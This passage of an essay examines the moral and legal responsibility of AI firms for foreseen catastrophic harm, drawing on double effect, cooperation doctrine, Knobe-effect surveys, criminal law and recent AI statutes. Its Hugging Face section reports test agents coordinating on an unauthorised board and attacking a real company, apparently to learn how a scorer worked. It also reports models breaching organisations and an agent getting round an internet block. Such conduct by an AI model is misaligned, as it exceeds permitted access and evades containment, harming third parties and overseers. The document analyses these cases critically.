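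Anthropic's written policy moved in the opposite direction. In February 2026 the company dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). By Walzer's standard this was a retreat, as if a pilot promised to fly low over houses unless somebody might shoot at him. Anthropic did pause some of its work later that year, so it was still willing to accept some losses, but it no longer promised to do so when its losses would be greatest.

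### If a rival would build it anyway

A firm doesn't justify a dangerous model just by pointing out that a rival would have built one like it, any more than a hired killer excuses himself by saying that his client would have found somebody else. A better argument would be that the firm's taking part makes a catastrophe less likely.

Suppose a reckless firm is about to release a model with a 1 in 200 chance of killing a million people, or 5,000 expected deaths. A careful firm could release an equally good model with only a 1 in 1,000 chance. If the careful firm releases first and takes all the customers, the reckless firm gives up, and the expected deaths fall from 5,000 to 1,000. The farmer would then be much like the child in the burning building, because he is already in danger and the careful firm's release is his best chance of escape. If these are the facts, the release seems justified,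 and even the farmer should want it to go ahead.

One reply is that people are specially responsible for what they do themselves. In *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), the philosopher Bernard Williams imagined George, an unemployed chemist who objects to chemical and biological weapons. A laboratory that develops them offers him a job, which will go to someone more enthusiastic about the work if he refuses. Williams thought that saying George should obviously take the job was far too simple because it ignores his integrity. This is persuasive for George, who would have to spend his life on work he hates, but less so for a company. The farmer has little reason to care about the company's integrity if preserving it makes him five times as likely to die.

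A much stronger reply is that a new competitor usually joins its rivals rather than replacing them. If both firms release their models, the expected deaths rise to 6,000. The careful firm then does more good than harm only if its presence makes the reckless firm's model more than a fifth safer, perhaps by showing that safety sells or by persuading governments to require it. Its presence could also have the opposite effect. If the reckless firm panics and skips half its tests, its risk might double to 1 in 100, bringing the expected deaths from both models to 11,000.

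Every firm can also tell itself that it is the careful one. Musk has suggested that he joined the AI race because it would happen without him, but each company that enters for that reason gives the others another rival. They can't all be making the world safer by trying to beat one another. A firm should be suspicious of an argument that its competitors find equally convincing about themselves, especially when they would all profit from accepting it.

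The argument also undermines the firm's appeal to the cures its model would deliver. If a rival would have released an equally capable model at the same time, that model would have delivered the cures too. A firm that doesn't count the deaths its rival would have caused can't count the lives its rival would have saved.

That doesn't refute the argument, because a firm may have good evidence that it makes its rivals safer. But the argument justifies taking part only while the firm has that effect. Companies in apartheid South Africa could similarly claim that they did more good by staying than by leaving. Rossouw describes how the Reverend Leon Sullivan dealt with this claim. Sullivan's principles required the companies to refuse to discriminate in their own operations and to press the government to end discrimination. If the government hadn't made the reforms by a set date, the companies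 were to leave unconditionally.

An AI firm that competes to make the industry safer could set itself a similar test by stating in advance what would show that its presence was making things worse, and what it would do then. Anthropic's rule about pausing only with a significant lead makes some sense if the main danger is falling behind less careful firms. But in a close race no firm has a significant lead, so if every firm followed the rule, none would pause, even if they all expected a disaster.

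A firm in that position could still promise to pause if its main rivals did too, with outside inspectors to check that everyone had stopped. Keeping that promise wouldn't put it behind any firm that also paused. If its rivals offered such a deal and it refused, it could no longer cite them as its reason for continuing.

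## Does it matter if the harm comes through a misuser or the AI system itself?

In most of the catastrophes that AI firms describe, the killing is done by a terrorist who makes a weapon with a model's help, or by a model that does something nobody asked it to do. The standard case, in which a release has a 1 in 1,000 chance of leading to a million deaths, could happen either way. A firm might argue that it would be less responsible for those deaths because its release led to them only through the actions of the terrorist or the model.

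### Another person's free choice

Criminal law in English-speaking countries gives this argument some support. The legal philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Tony Honoré said that someone who makes a harm possible normally isn't criminally responsible for it if another person independently, freely and knowingly chooses to cause it. Many people think morality works the same way. In *Accountability and Intervening Agency*, Bazargan-Forward (2016) compares the other person, on this view, to a resistor in an electrical circuit, because responsibility is supposed to weaken as it passes through them.

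He tests it with two cases. In one, a construction worker carelessly leaves the keys in a bulldozer overnight, and a vandal takes it for a joyride and damages property. In the other, the worker forgets to lock the parking brake before a gale, and the wind pushes the bulldozer into the property. If free choices reduce other people's responsibility, the worker is less responsible for the vandal's damage than for the wind's. The legal scholar Sanford Kadish thought people do judge such cases differently, but admitted that the source of this view is "a bit mysterious".

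This view has some merit. A chemistry teacher couldn't do her job if she had to answer for every pupil who might one day make a bomb, and people generally have to trust others to obey the law. But this is a reason to let people ignore unlikely crimes, so it doesn't excuse the worker if vandals have already stolen three bulldozers from the site that year.

Bazargan-Forward considers another explanation, that a harm is often less likely when it depends on someone else's decision. Suppose there is a 1 in 50 chance that a terrorist will try to use a model for an attack, and a 1 in 20 chance that the attempt will succeed. The risk from releasing the model is then 1 in 1,000. But this figure already includes the chance that the terrorist decides to attack, so a firm that uses it can't discount the risk again on the grounds that he would be choosing freely.

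In *How to Be Morally Responsible for Another's Free Intentional Action*, Blomberg (2023) rejects the resistor view. In his example, Stringer wants Mouzone dead. He truthfully tells Omar that Mouzone murdered the person Omar loved, knowing there is an 80% chance that Omar will kill Mouzone, and Omar does. Blomberg thinks Stringer is as much to blame as if he had shot at Mouzone himself with the same chance of killing him. Omar is fully to blame too, but that doesn't reduce Stringer's blame, because blame isn't a fixed amount that people have to divide between them.

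Unlike Stringer, an AI firm doesn't want the attack. Blomberg thinks people who recklessly or negligently bring about someone else's crime can be partly to blame for it. On his account, the firm deserves less blame than Stringer because it didn't intend the deaths, and the terrorist's free choice doesn't reduce its blame any further. Blomberg accepts that the legal rule may still be good policy, since courts often can't find out what someone foresaw. That reason is weaker when a firm has published its predictions.

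Bazargan-Forward leaves open whether the terrorist's choice makes the firm's conduct any better, but he argues that it makes the terrorist's conduct worse, because the terrorist wrongs the firm as well as his victims by making the firm answerable for a crime it didn't want. This is plausible if the terrorist tricked his way past serious safeguards. But Bazargan-Forward also imagines a man who gets rid of his gun collection by throwing it out of his car window in a crime-ridden part of town. A criminal who commits a murder with one of the guns wrongs the man too, but the man would be a hypocrite to complain. A firm that released a dangerous model without safeguards would be in the same position.

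### Formal and material cooperation

Catholic theologians have considered for centuries when people may do something that helps a wrongdoer. They call such help *cooperation*, even if the helper hopes the wrongdoer will fail. In the eighteenth century, Alphonsus Liguori defined *formal cooperation* as help that shares the wrongdoer's bad intention and *material cooperation* as help that does not. On this view, formal cooperation is always wrong, but material cooperation may be permissible because the wrongdoing is only a side effect of what the helper does.

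Someone can cooperate formally in an act she hates. In Germain Grisez's *Formal and Material Cooperation in Others' Wrongdoing* (1997), Christine runs an agency for temporary workers, and a client wants her to arrange for an escort service to supply the client with prostitutes. She finds this repugnant but agrees in order to win the client's other business. Her cooperation is formal because her plan depends on the escort service doing its part. EWTN's *Co-operation In Evil* takes the same view of someone who profits directly from another person's wrongdoing. A firm whose criminal customers renew their subscriptions only if their attacks succeed would therefore be cooperating formally, even if it deplored the attacks.

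The firm in the standard case cooperates materially at most. NCBC's *Principle of Cooperation in Evil*, a guide from American Catholic bioethicists, counts an act as cooperation only if the helper knows that it will specifically contribute to the wrongdoer's act. By that definition, a firm that knows only that some unidentified customer might misuse its model may not be cooperating with anyone. But it would still impose a risk, and would need just as good a reason.

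Grisez warns that even moral advisers often treat formal cooperation as the only serious problem. Nobody can avoid material cooperation, since letter carriers deliver pornography and grocers sell food to gluttons. But material cooperation needs a stronger reason if the wrong is graver, more likely or harmful to more people, if refusing to help would probably stop the wrongdoer, or if the helper could achieve the same good in another way.

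The helper's closeness to the wrongdoing matters too. The Anscombe Bioethics Centre's *Cooperation with Evil* (2022) measures closeness by the helper's place in the process that leads to the harm, not by physical distance. A company that sells arms to a government with a record of unjust wars is close to that government's next unjust war, even from another continent, while the companies that supply the arms maker with metals and plastics are remote. The centre thinks the arms sales would probably be wrong even if the seller didn't share the government's aims. *Formal and Material Cooperation in Evil* classes selling biological toxins to terrorists as close material cooperation.

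Grisez also considers what cooperation does to the helper. Helen, a secretary, types letters that she knows contain lies. She may begin by correcting the grammar and end by making the lies more convincing, and after a few pay rises she will find it hard to leave. A firm that relies on revenue from customers it suspects of misuse faces a similar temptation. In another example, Pedro buys produce for a grocery chain from growers who mistreat their workers. If he campaigns against the mistreatment while still buying from them, people may not take him seriously. AI firms have much the same problem when they warn about a danger and sell products that add to it.

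Grisez doesn't believe that anyone can measure all these considerations on a single scale. According to the magazine America, the Jesuit theologian Henry Davis thought material cooperation was the hardest principle in moral theology to apply. Comparing two products is easier than judging one on its own.

### Encrypted phones and weapons

Monge and Hsieh discuss phone encryption that terrorists may use. Suppose a company sells phones that scramble messages so well that even the company can't read them. It would sell almost as many if no terrorist ever bought one, so it doesn't intend any attack that terrorists plan on its phones. It also has a serious reason to sell them, because encryption protects bank customers, journalists and people hiding from violent partners.

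The company must then look for a less harmful way to protect these people. It could build a backdoor for the police, but thieves and hostile governments might find it, and the terrorists could switch to another app. So it is probably permissible for the company to sell the phones as they are.

A firm whose model could help someone build a weapon doesn't need the wrongdoing either, but the rest of the comparison is less favourable.

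| | Encrypted phone | Model that could help build a weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company's plan need the wrongdoing? | No | No |
| What does the wrongdoer gain? | Secrecy | Expertise |
| Could he get similar help elsewhere? | Usually | Perhaps not |
| How many people might die? | Perhaps thousands | Perhaps millions |
| Can the company block the misuse and keep most of the benefits? | Hardly | To a large extent |

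In its *System Card* for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 (June 2026), Anthropic said that Mythos 5 without safeguards "can significantly uplift well-resourced threat actors", meaning it could make capable attackers considerably more dangerous. But Anthropic judged that the model hadn't reached the company's threshold for helping people make novel chemical or biological weapons.

Well-resourced attackers might succeed without any model, so a firm should count only the risk its model adds. That added risk can still be large. Suppose a group has a 2% chance of killing a million people without the model and a 3% chance with it. The extra percentage point amounts to 10,000 expected deaths, ten times as many as in the standard case.

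But Anthropic was describing the model without safeguards, and the danger from a release depends on how well they work. The phone company can't weaken its encryption for terrorists alone, but an AI firm can make its model refuse to help with weapons and still let it help with tax returns. It can also reserve the most sensitive biology for laboratories it has checked. Some honest students will get worse answers, but that is a small harm. A firm that skips such precautions can't use the phone company's defence. A firm that lets anyone download its model will find the release harder to justify, because users may be able to remove the safeguards.

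*Operational Agency* (2026), an article about legal responsibility for AI, similarly argues that a user's malicious request may replace the developer's conduct as the legal cause of a harm, but the developer may still share liability if it negligently built a tool that was easy to exploit.

### When the AI system does the harm

A model could also cause a disaster that nobody wanted. In 2004 Andreas Matthias coined the term *responsibility gap* for cases where nobody seems responsible for what a machine does. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026) traces such gaps to a lack of control. If a machine behaves in ways that its manufacturer can't foresee, the manufacturer is hard to blame, so society must either ban the machine or accept the gap.

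Unpredictable behavior makes it hard to blame a manufacturer that had no way of knowing about the danger, but it is a poor excuse for a firm that has published a rating of the risk that its model will act on its own. Such a firm may not know what the model will do, but it was aware of that uncertainty when it released the model.

The firm could argue that the model is an intervening agent, like the vandal with the bulldozer. Hart and Honoré's principle requires a free and informed choice, and philosophers have traditionally required much the same for moral responsibility. *The Ethics of Autonomous AI Agents for Offensive Security* (2026) suggests that systems which select their own targets raise the question of whether they have this freedom. Selecting a target can't be enough, because a heat-seeking missile does that. But even if a future model chose freely, the firm would have trained it,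 whereas the firm did nothing to form the terrorist's motives. A father who raises his son to be violent and then hands him a gun is still responsible for the shooting, even if the son is old enough to share the blame.

An AI firm whose system might cause harm is in a similar position to the owner of a tiger. The owner can't predict when the tiger will attack or whom, but he knows that tigers attack people, so he has to keep it locked up. If it escapes and hurts someone, he can't excuse himself by saying that the tiger chose to attack. The firm has even less of an excuse, because its training shapes what its model tries to do, while the owner didn't give the tiger its instincts.

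An employee is more like an AI agent in some ways, since both can follow instructions and work through long tasks alone. If a bank clerk steals from a customer, the bank may owe compensation, but the clerk deserves most of the blame. An AI agent has no money of its own to pay compensation, and it is unclear what punishing it would achieve. *Legal Responsibilities Using Autonomous Agents For Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes a possible progression in which people treat AI agents first as artefacts, then as minors, and only later as responsible individuals. If that happens, the agents may deserve some blame, but by Blomberg's argument this wouldn't necessarily reduce the blame the firms deserve.

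The simplest comparison for an AI system that causes harm itself is a faulty machine. If a car's brakes fail because of a bad design, the manufacturer can't avoid responsibility by calling the brakes an intervening agent. *Operational Agency* takes this view of AI systems with a high-risk design, and treats their harmful acts as the result of a risk the developer created. The comparison is right about responsibility, but it makes precautions look too easy, because a model pursuing a goal, unlike brakes, might search for a way around a safety device.

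According to *Acting with AI* (2026), the California law AB 316 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from relying on the system's autonomy as a standalone defence.

It can still be hard to tell *which* people are responsible. *Agents of Chaos* (2026) concludes that current designs don't make clear whether responsibility should fall on an agent's owner, the user who prompted it or the organisation that deployed it. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) points out that an agent's owner might die, or hide behind anonymous shell companies, while the agent keeps running. These difficulties largely disappear when a firm is testing its own model.

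### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, during a cybersecurity test. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. METR thought they joined mainly to understand how the test's scorer worked. OpenAI discovered on 20 July, a week after the attack ended, that its agents were probably responsible, according to its *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026).

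The break-in was a side effect, because OpenAI could have measured its agents' hacking ability without them attacking a real company. But OpenAI had built the agents and was running the test, so it couldn't blame a terrorist or a careless customer.

OpenAI could fairly say that it hadn't foreseen hundreds of agents joining an attack on this particular company. But it had tried to isolate them, which suggests it foresaw that they might get out and do harm, just as a tiger's owner can foresee that it might bite somebody without knowing which neighbour it will bite.

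One escape should also change what a firm expects next. Suppose a firm is 95% sure that its containment is good, meaning agents break out in only 1 test in 1,000, and thinks there is a 5% chance that it is poor, meaning they break out in 1 test in 20. If an agent breaks out in the next test, the firm should be only about 28% sure that its containment is good. If it carried on as though it were still 95% sure, it would be stifling its doubts, as Clifford's shipowner did.

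Other firms can learn from the attack too, because OpenAI and METR published their findings in August. Anthropic had disclosed in July that its own models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured tests, according to Anadolu Agency's *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026). After that summer, no developer of similar models could reasonably claim not to know that its models might break out of a test.

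A firm could foresee a break-in without foreseeing mass death, and it could still reasonably think a catastrophe unlikely. But it could no longer base that belief on the assumption that its models will stay in the systems where it runs them.

Bomann-Larsen and Wiggen hold a company *responsible* for a foreseeable side effect if it goes ahead, and *blameworthy* if it could have prevented the harm or made little effort to reduce it. Firms will find it hard to deny responsibility for another break-in, so disputes are likely to be about their precautions. When another OpenAI agent got round a block on internet access in September, the company could reasonably say that it had tried to prevent this, but not that nobody could have foreseen it.

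## How do ordinary people and the law judge foreseen harm?

The doctrine of double effect gets much of its support from what people think about cases like the two bombers. Researchers have put similar cases to tens of thousands of people, and the results support the doctrine less than its defenders might have expected.

### The chairman's new programme

Knobe (2003), in *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language*, gave each of 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two short stories. In the first, a vice-president tells a company's chairman that a new programme will increase profits but also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, and it harms the environment. The second story is almost identical in wording, but the programme *helps*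 the environment, and the chairman doesn't care about that either.

Each person was randomly assigned to read one of the two stories. Of those who read about the harm, 82% said the chairman had harmed the environment intentionally. Of those who read about the benefit, only 23% said he had helped it intentionally. This is odd, because the chairman seems to have the same state of mind in both stories. He expects a side effect and is indifferent to it.

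Knobe ran a second experiment, with 42 people, to test whether the result was peculiar to companies or pollution. In this story, a lieutenant sends a squad to the top of a hill and cares only about taking it. His order moves the soldiers into the enemy's line of fire in one version and out of it in the other. In the first version, 77% said that he intentionally put the soldiers in danger. In the second, 30% said that he intentionally took them out of it. Across both experiments, people's ratings averaged 4.8 out of 6 for blame and 1.4 for praise.

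These samples were tiny, but the finding has held up well. *Many Labs 2* (Klein et al., 2018) repeated the chairman experiment with 7,982 people, who rated from 1 to 7 how far they agreed that he had acted intentionally. The average was 5.34 for the harm and 2.17 for the benefit, a slightly bigger gap than in the original. Several other well-known effects in the same project shrank to almost nothing.

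Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put the question to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany and found an even wider gap: 90.5% called the harm intentional, and 7.5% called the benefit intentional. Managers were more likely than other people to say that the chairman had done the harm intentionally, but this result came from an exploratory analysis that tested many characteristics at once, so it may not hold up. The effect may not be universal, since Rasouli Manesh, in *Examining the replicability of the knobe effect*, tried several stories on an Iranian sample and didn't find it in any of them.

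### "Intentionally" and "intended"

The Knobe effect is a problem for double effect because the doctrine requires people to first decide whether a harm is intended, and then use the answer to judge whether the action is permissible. If they instead call a harm intentional because they think it is bad, they are reasoning in a circle. Perhaps people say that the terror bomber intends his victims' deaths only because they already think he is worse than the tactical bomber.

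Defenders of double effect can reply that doing something intentionally is different from intending it. Suppose a man mows his lawn at six on a Sunday morning, knowing that he will wake the neighbours. Many people would say he wakes them intentionally. But he doesn't intend to wake them, because he would still achieve his aim if they slept through the noise. The philosopher Michael Bratman allows for cases like this, in which someone brings about a side effect intentionally without intending it.

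The chairman is like the man with the lawnmower. The company would have made just as much money if his programme had turned out to be harmless. By the test of whether any step of a plan would fail without the harm, he doesn't intend to harm the environment, regardless of how people surveyed in a park describe what he did.

This is a good reply, but a defender who sets aside what people say about the chairman can't then rely on what they say about the bombers to show who intends what. Knobe himself didn't think ordinary usage could settle the matter, since people might call a side effect intentional and be wrong.

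Fred Adams and Annie Steadman suggested instead that people say "intentionally" to convey that the chairman is to blame, because answering "no" would sound like letting him off. Knobe notes in his response that they accept his finding about how people use the word. Their explanation is plausible, but the German survey counts slightly against it. Respondents answered a question about blame before the one about intention, so they had already had a chance to condemn the chairman, and nine in ten still said he had done the harm intentionally.

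There is also evidence that people sometimes reason in the order the doctrine requires. Cushman and Young (2011) found that whether a harm was a means or a side effect influenced how intentional people thought it was, which in turn influenced their moral judgements. The distinction also affected their judgements about non-moral matters. So moral disapproval probably isn't the only influence on people's judgements about intention, even if it distorts some of them.

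For a company, the most important result may be that people still blamed the chairman when they didn't think he had acted intentionally. In the German survey, 110 of the people who read about the harm took this view. On a scale from 1 for no blame to 6 for the most severe, they gave him 3.7 on average, compared with 5.3 from everyone else.

An AI firm could fairly object that it isn't much like the chairman. He is certain of the harm and says he doesn't care, whereas the firm in the standard case thinks a disaster is unlikely and doesn't want one. People might judge the firm more kindly for both reasons, though they might also judge it more harshly because a million deaths are worse than unspecified damage to the environment.

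### Pushing, diverting and looping

Researchers have also tested the distinction between means and side effects directly, mostly with hypothetical cases about runaway trolleys. Klein and colleagues found that 71% of people thought it permissible to divert a trolley so that it killed one person instead of five, but only 17% thought it permissible to save the five by pushing a large man into its path. The one person's death is a side effect in the first case, and the large man's body is a means in the second, so these results seem to support double effect.

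But pushing a man to his death also involves touching him. The looping track that Kamm and Liao argued about allows a fairer comparison, because nobody touches the man on the loop in either version. In one version, his body stops the trolley. In the other, a heavy object behind him would have stopped it anyway, so his death is a side effect. The gap is much smaller here, with 53% accepting his death as a means and 64% accepting it as a side effect.

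People tend to judge harm to be worse when it is a means to an end than when it is a side effect. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, pooled 101 published and unpublished studies with 24,058 participants to find out how much this difference depends on physical contact. In 40 of the studies, one group rated a case where the harm was a means, and another group rated a case where it was a side effect. Harm as a means was rated worse by an average of 0.87 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary). The difference was 0.99 when using the victim involved personal contact and 0.41 when it didn't.

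If the ratings follow a bell curve, a difference of 0.99 means that about 84% of the people who read about harm as a means judged it more harshly than the average person who read about harm as a side effect. For a difference of 0.41, the figure is about 66%, and 50% would mean that the distinction made no difference. People do seem to care whether a harm is a means or a side effect, but the distinction seems to matter much more to them when someone gets pushed.

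Studies of the loop version of the trolley problem disagree about whether people accept a death more readily as a side effect than as a means. Feltz and May list two in which about 15 percentage points more people accepted it as a side effect, and two in which the percentages were the same. They think the studies that found no difference were probably too small to detect one.

Psychologists and philosophers disagree about why contact affects people's judgments. Joshua Greene thinks that people have a kind of mental alarm that goes off at typical acts of violence, which tend to involve both contact and harm as a means. If he is right, people aren't applying double effect. The alternative is that contact merely helps people notice that someone is being used. Feltz and May compare contact to having your eyes open, which you need in order to see that an object is red but which isn't evidence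 of its colour. Their data fit this explanation, but they point out that defenders of double effect don't usually think their distinction is so hard to notice.

The same pattern appears in many countries. *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2020) reports answers from 70,000 visitors to a website. On average, 81% would divert the trolley in the ordinary case, 72% would do so in the loop case, and 51% would push the man. The order was the same in all 42 countries, though people in some countries were far more willing to sacrifice someone. The participants were volunteers, and the researchers estimated that a third were young, college-educated men.

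Awad and colleagues think such a consistent order probably comes from basic features of human thought rather than from local culture. According to *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas* (2025), they offered no evidence for this. Their guess is reasonable, but people in very different countries could also have learned the same rule because it is useful everywhere.

### What a survey can show about morality

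Surveys can test the factual claims that philosophers make when arguing about double effect, but they can't settle whether harm as a means is worse, because even a unanimous public could be mistaken. McMahan defends the doctrine partly on the grounds that it explains too many firm convictions for us to abandon it. If some of those convictions weaken when nobody physically touches the victim, there is less for the doctrine to explain. The loop results suggest that some of the conviction remains, but less than the bomber cases would lead one to expect.

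These surveys also can't show what people think about risky AI releases. In the trolley problem, someone is certain to die, and the person at the switch is trying to save five lives rather than make money. To learn how people judge the standard case, researchers would have to ask about an action taken for profit that carries a small chance of enormous harm.

How ordinary people think about intention matters in court because jurors often have to decide what a defendant intended. If the Knobe effect influences jurors too, they may be more likely to find that a harm was intentional when they think it was very bad.

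### Purpose and knowledge

The Model Penal Code, which the American Law Institute published in 1962 as a template for state criminal law, distinguishes four states of mind. The table shows how each applies when someone causes a death.

| State of mind | What it requires | Usual offence |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Causing the death was the person's conscious object | Murder |
| Knowledge | The person was aware that the death was practically certain | Murder |
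| Recklessness | The person consciously disregarded a substantial and unjustifiable risk of it | Manslaughter |
| Negligence | The person should have been aware of such a risk | Negligent homicide |

Suppose a man insures some cargo and puts a bomb on the plane carrying it. He wants the insurance money and would be glad if everyone on board survived. Their deaths are a side effect, because he would collect the money even if they lived. But he knows they will almost certainly die, so killing them is murder under the Code, just as if he had set out to kill them.

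The Code therefore treats near-certain foresight like purpose in the ordinary law of murder. This doesn't contradict double effect, which also condemns the bomber for killing a planeload of people for money. But it shows that lawmakers can do without the distinction between intending and foreseeing death in the cases where philosophers use it most. The tactical bomber also knows that people will die. If the law permits his raid, it does so because the laws of war justify it, since not wanting to kill civilians isn't enough by itself.

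Purpose still matters in other parts of the law. Under the Code, a person is an accomplice to someone else's crime only if he has the purpose of promoting or facilitating it. A firm that knew a customer was planning an attack, but wanted only his subscription fee, might not be an accomplice to murder, though it could still be guilty of its own offence, such as manslaughter. This rule is close to Liguori's distinction between formal and material cooperation.

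The law also tends not to treat statistical knowledge as intention. In US civil law, a person generally counts as intending a harm if they are substantially certain that it will result. Taken literally, this rule would mean that every large car maker intends to injure people, because some of its cars are sure to crash. The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of the law, therefore suggests limiting the rule to harm to a particular victim or to a small group in a particular place. The rule would then probably not cover a firm whose product was certain to kill 1,000 strangers scattered across the world. This limit makes sense for cars, but it treats a firm more leniently when the deaths it causes are spread over a larger population.

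### Virtual certainty in English law

In English law, murder requires an intention to kill or cause serious injury. In *R v Woollin* (1998), a man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution didn't claim that the man wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. The trial judge told the jury they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a *substantial risk* of serious injury.

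The House of Lords, then the country's highest court, decided that this bar was too low and reduced the conviction to manslaughter. In such a case, a jury may find that the defendant intended death or serious injury only if one of those outcomes was a *virtual certainty*, barring some unforeseen intervention, and he knew it was. The Court of Appeal later explained in *R v Matthews and Alleyne* (2003) that jurors who are sure of both things may find intention but don't have to. This leaves them some room to be influenced by how wicked they think the defendant was.

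In 2000, doctors asked the Court of Appeal whether they could separate conjoined twins, known as Jodie and Mary, who would both die within months if they stayed joined. The operation would probably save Jodie and would certainly kill Mary. Two of the three judges held that, under *Woollin*, the surgeons would intend Mary's death. The third disagreed, because killing her wasn't their purpose. All three allowed the operation, but the two who found intention needed a separate justification, which was that Mary couldn't survive anyway and was killing her sister.

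An AI firm in the standard case falls far short of the threshold in *Woollin*, because a 1 in 1,000 chance is not a virtual certainty. If the worst happened, a prosecutor would struggle to prove murder from foresight alone. A charge based on recklessness would be more likely to succeed.

### Recklessness already includes a test of justification

Under the Model Penal Code, a person is reckless only if the risk he takes is unjustifiable as well as substantial. The commentary gives the example of a surgeon who knows an operation is very likely to kill the patient but performs it because the patient has no safer chance. The surgeon isn't reckless, because the risk is justified. English law has a similar rule. In *R v G* (2003), the House of Lords held that a person is reckless about a result if he is aware of a risk of it and it is unreasonable, in the circumstances he knows of, to take that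 risk.

The test for recklessness resembles the proportionality condition in double effect, since both require a good enough reason for creating an unwanted danger. A firm charged with recklessness can't defend itself by proving that it didn't intend any deaths, because recklessness doesn't require intent. It has to show that it was unaware of the risk, that the risk was too small to count, or that it had a good enough reason to take it. The jury compares the firm's conduct with that of a law-abiding person, so the firm's own opinion of its reasons doesn't settle the matter.

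Whether a 1 in 1,000 chance is "substantial" is debatable. A defence lawyer would point out that the release would be harmless 999 times out of 1,000. A prosecutor would reply that under the Code jurors must consider the nature of the risk as well as its degree, and that an engineer who knowingly left a dam with a 1 in 1,000 chance of drowning a city would hardly be acquitted on the ground that disaster was unlikely. The prosecutor's argument seems stronger, though a court could disagree.

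Under the Code, taking an unjustified risk is a crime only if it is also a gross deviation from how a law-abiding person would behave, and the prosecution has to prove this beyond reasonable doubt. In 1978 three teenagers in Indiana died in a fire after a van hit their Ford Pinto from behind. A local prosecutor charged Ford with reckless homicide, and in 1980 a jury acquitted the company. An acquittal like this doesn't establish that the risk was morally justified.

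Creating a risk can be a crime even if nobody dies. The Code makes it an offence to recklessly place other people in danger of death or serious injury, and it presumes recklessness when someone knowingly points a gun at another person, whether or not he thinks it is loaded. This offence covers a man who plays Russian roulette on his sleeping neighbour. But the offence is minor, and prosecutors would have trouble using it against a firm whose release had so far hurt nobody.

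### Catastrophic risk in AI statutes

Lawmakers have begun to regulate catastrophic risks from AI before anyone is hurt. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material risk" that a developer's most advanced models will materially contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage. The incident must also happen in one of several ways, such as a model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control.

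This definition doesn't depend on what the developer intends. It also sets no minimum probability, so the firm in the standard case couldn't escape the law just by pointing to its odds, although it might argue that a 1 in 1,000 chance isn't "material". Whatever their intentions, the largest developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report serious safety incidents. They may not make materially false or misleading statements about these risks, but the law excuses a statement that was reasonable and made in good faith.

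The European Union's AI Act similarly includes "reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on public health and safety in its definition of systemic risk. Companies that make the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce such risks whether or not they want the harm.

Texas's Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act, in force since January 2026, makes liability depend on intention. It prohibits developing or deploying an AI system in a way that "intentionally aims" to encourage people to harm themselves, harm others or commit crimes. A company that knew its chatbot would encourage some users to harm themselves, but aimed only to keep them talking, could argue that it hadn't broken this rule. The rule applies to malicious developers, who are rare, but may not apply to careless ones.

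The RAISE Act, as New York's legislature passed it in June 2025, went further than California's law. It would have banned large developers from deploying a model if doing so created an "unreasonable risk of critical harm". Critical harm meant at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. The bill also covered harm caused through a criminal's conduct, but only if that conduct was a reasonably foreseeable and probable consequence of the developer's actions and the developer could reasonably have prevented it. A firm could therefore have broken the law by taking an unreasonable risk, even if it wanted no harm and none occurred.

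Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that brought it much closer to California's and removed the ban on deployment. The final version takes effect in January 2027. Like SB 53, it mainly requires large developers to explain how they handle catastrophic risks and to report what goes wrong. Neither law requires a firm to show that the benefits of a release are worth the danger.
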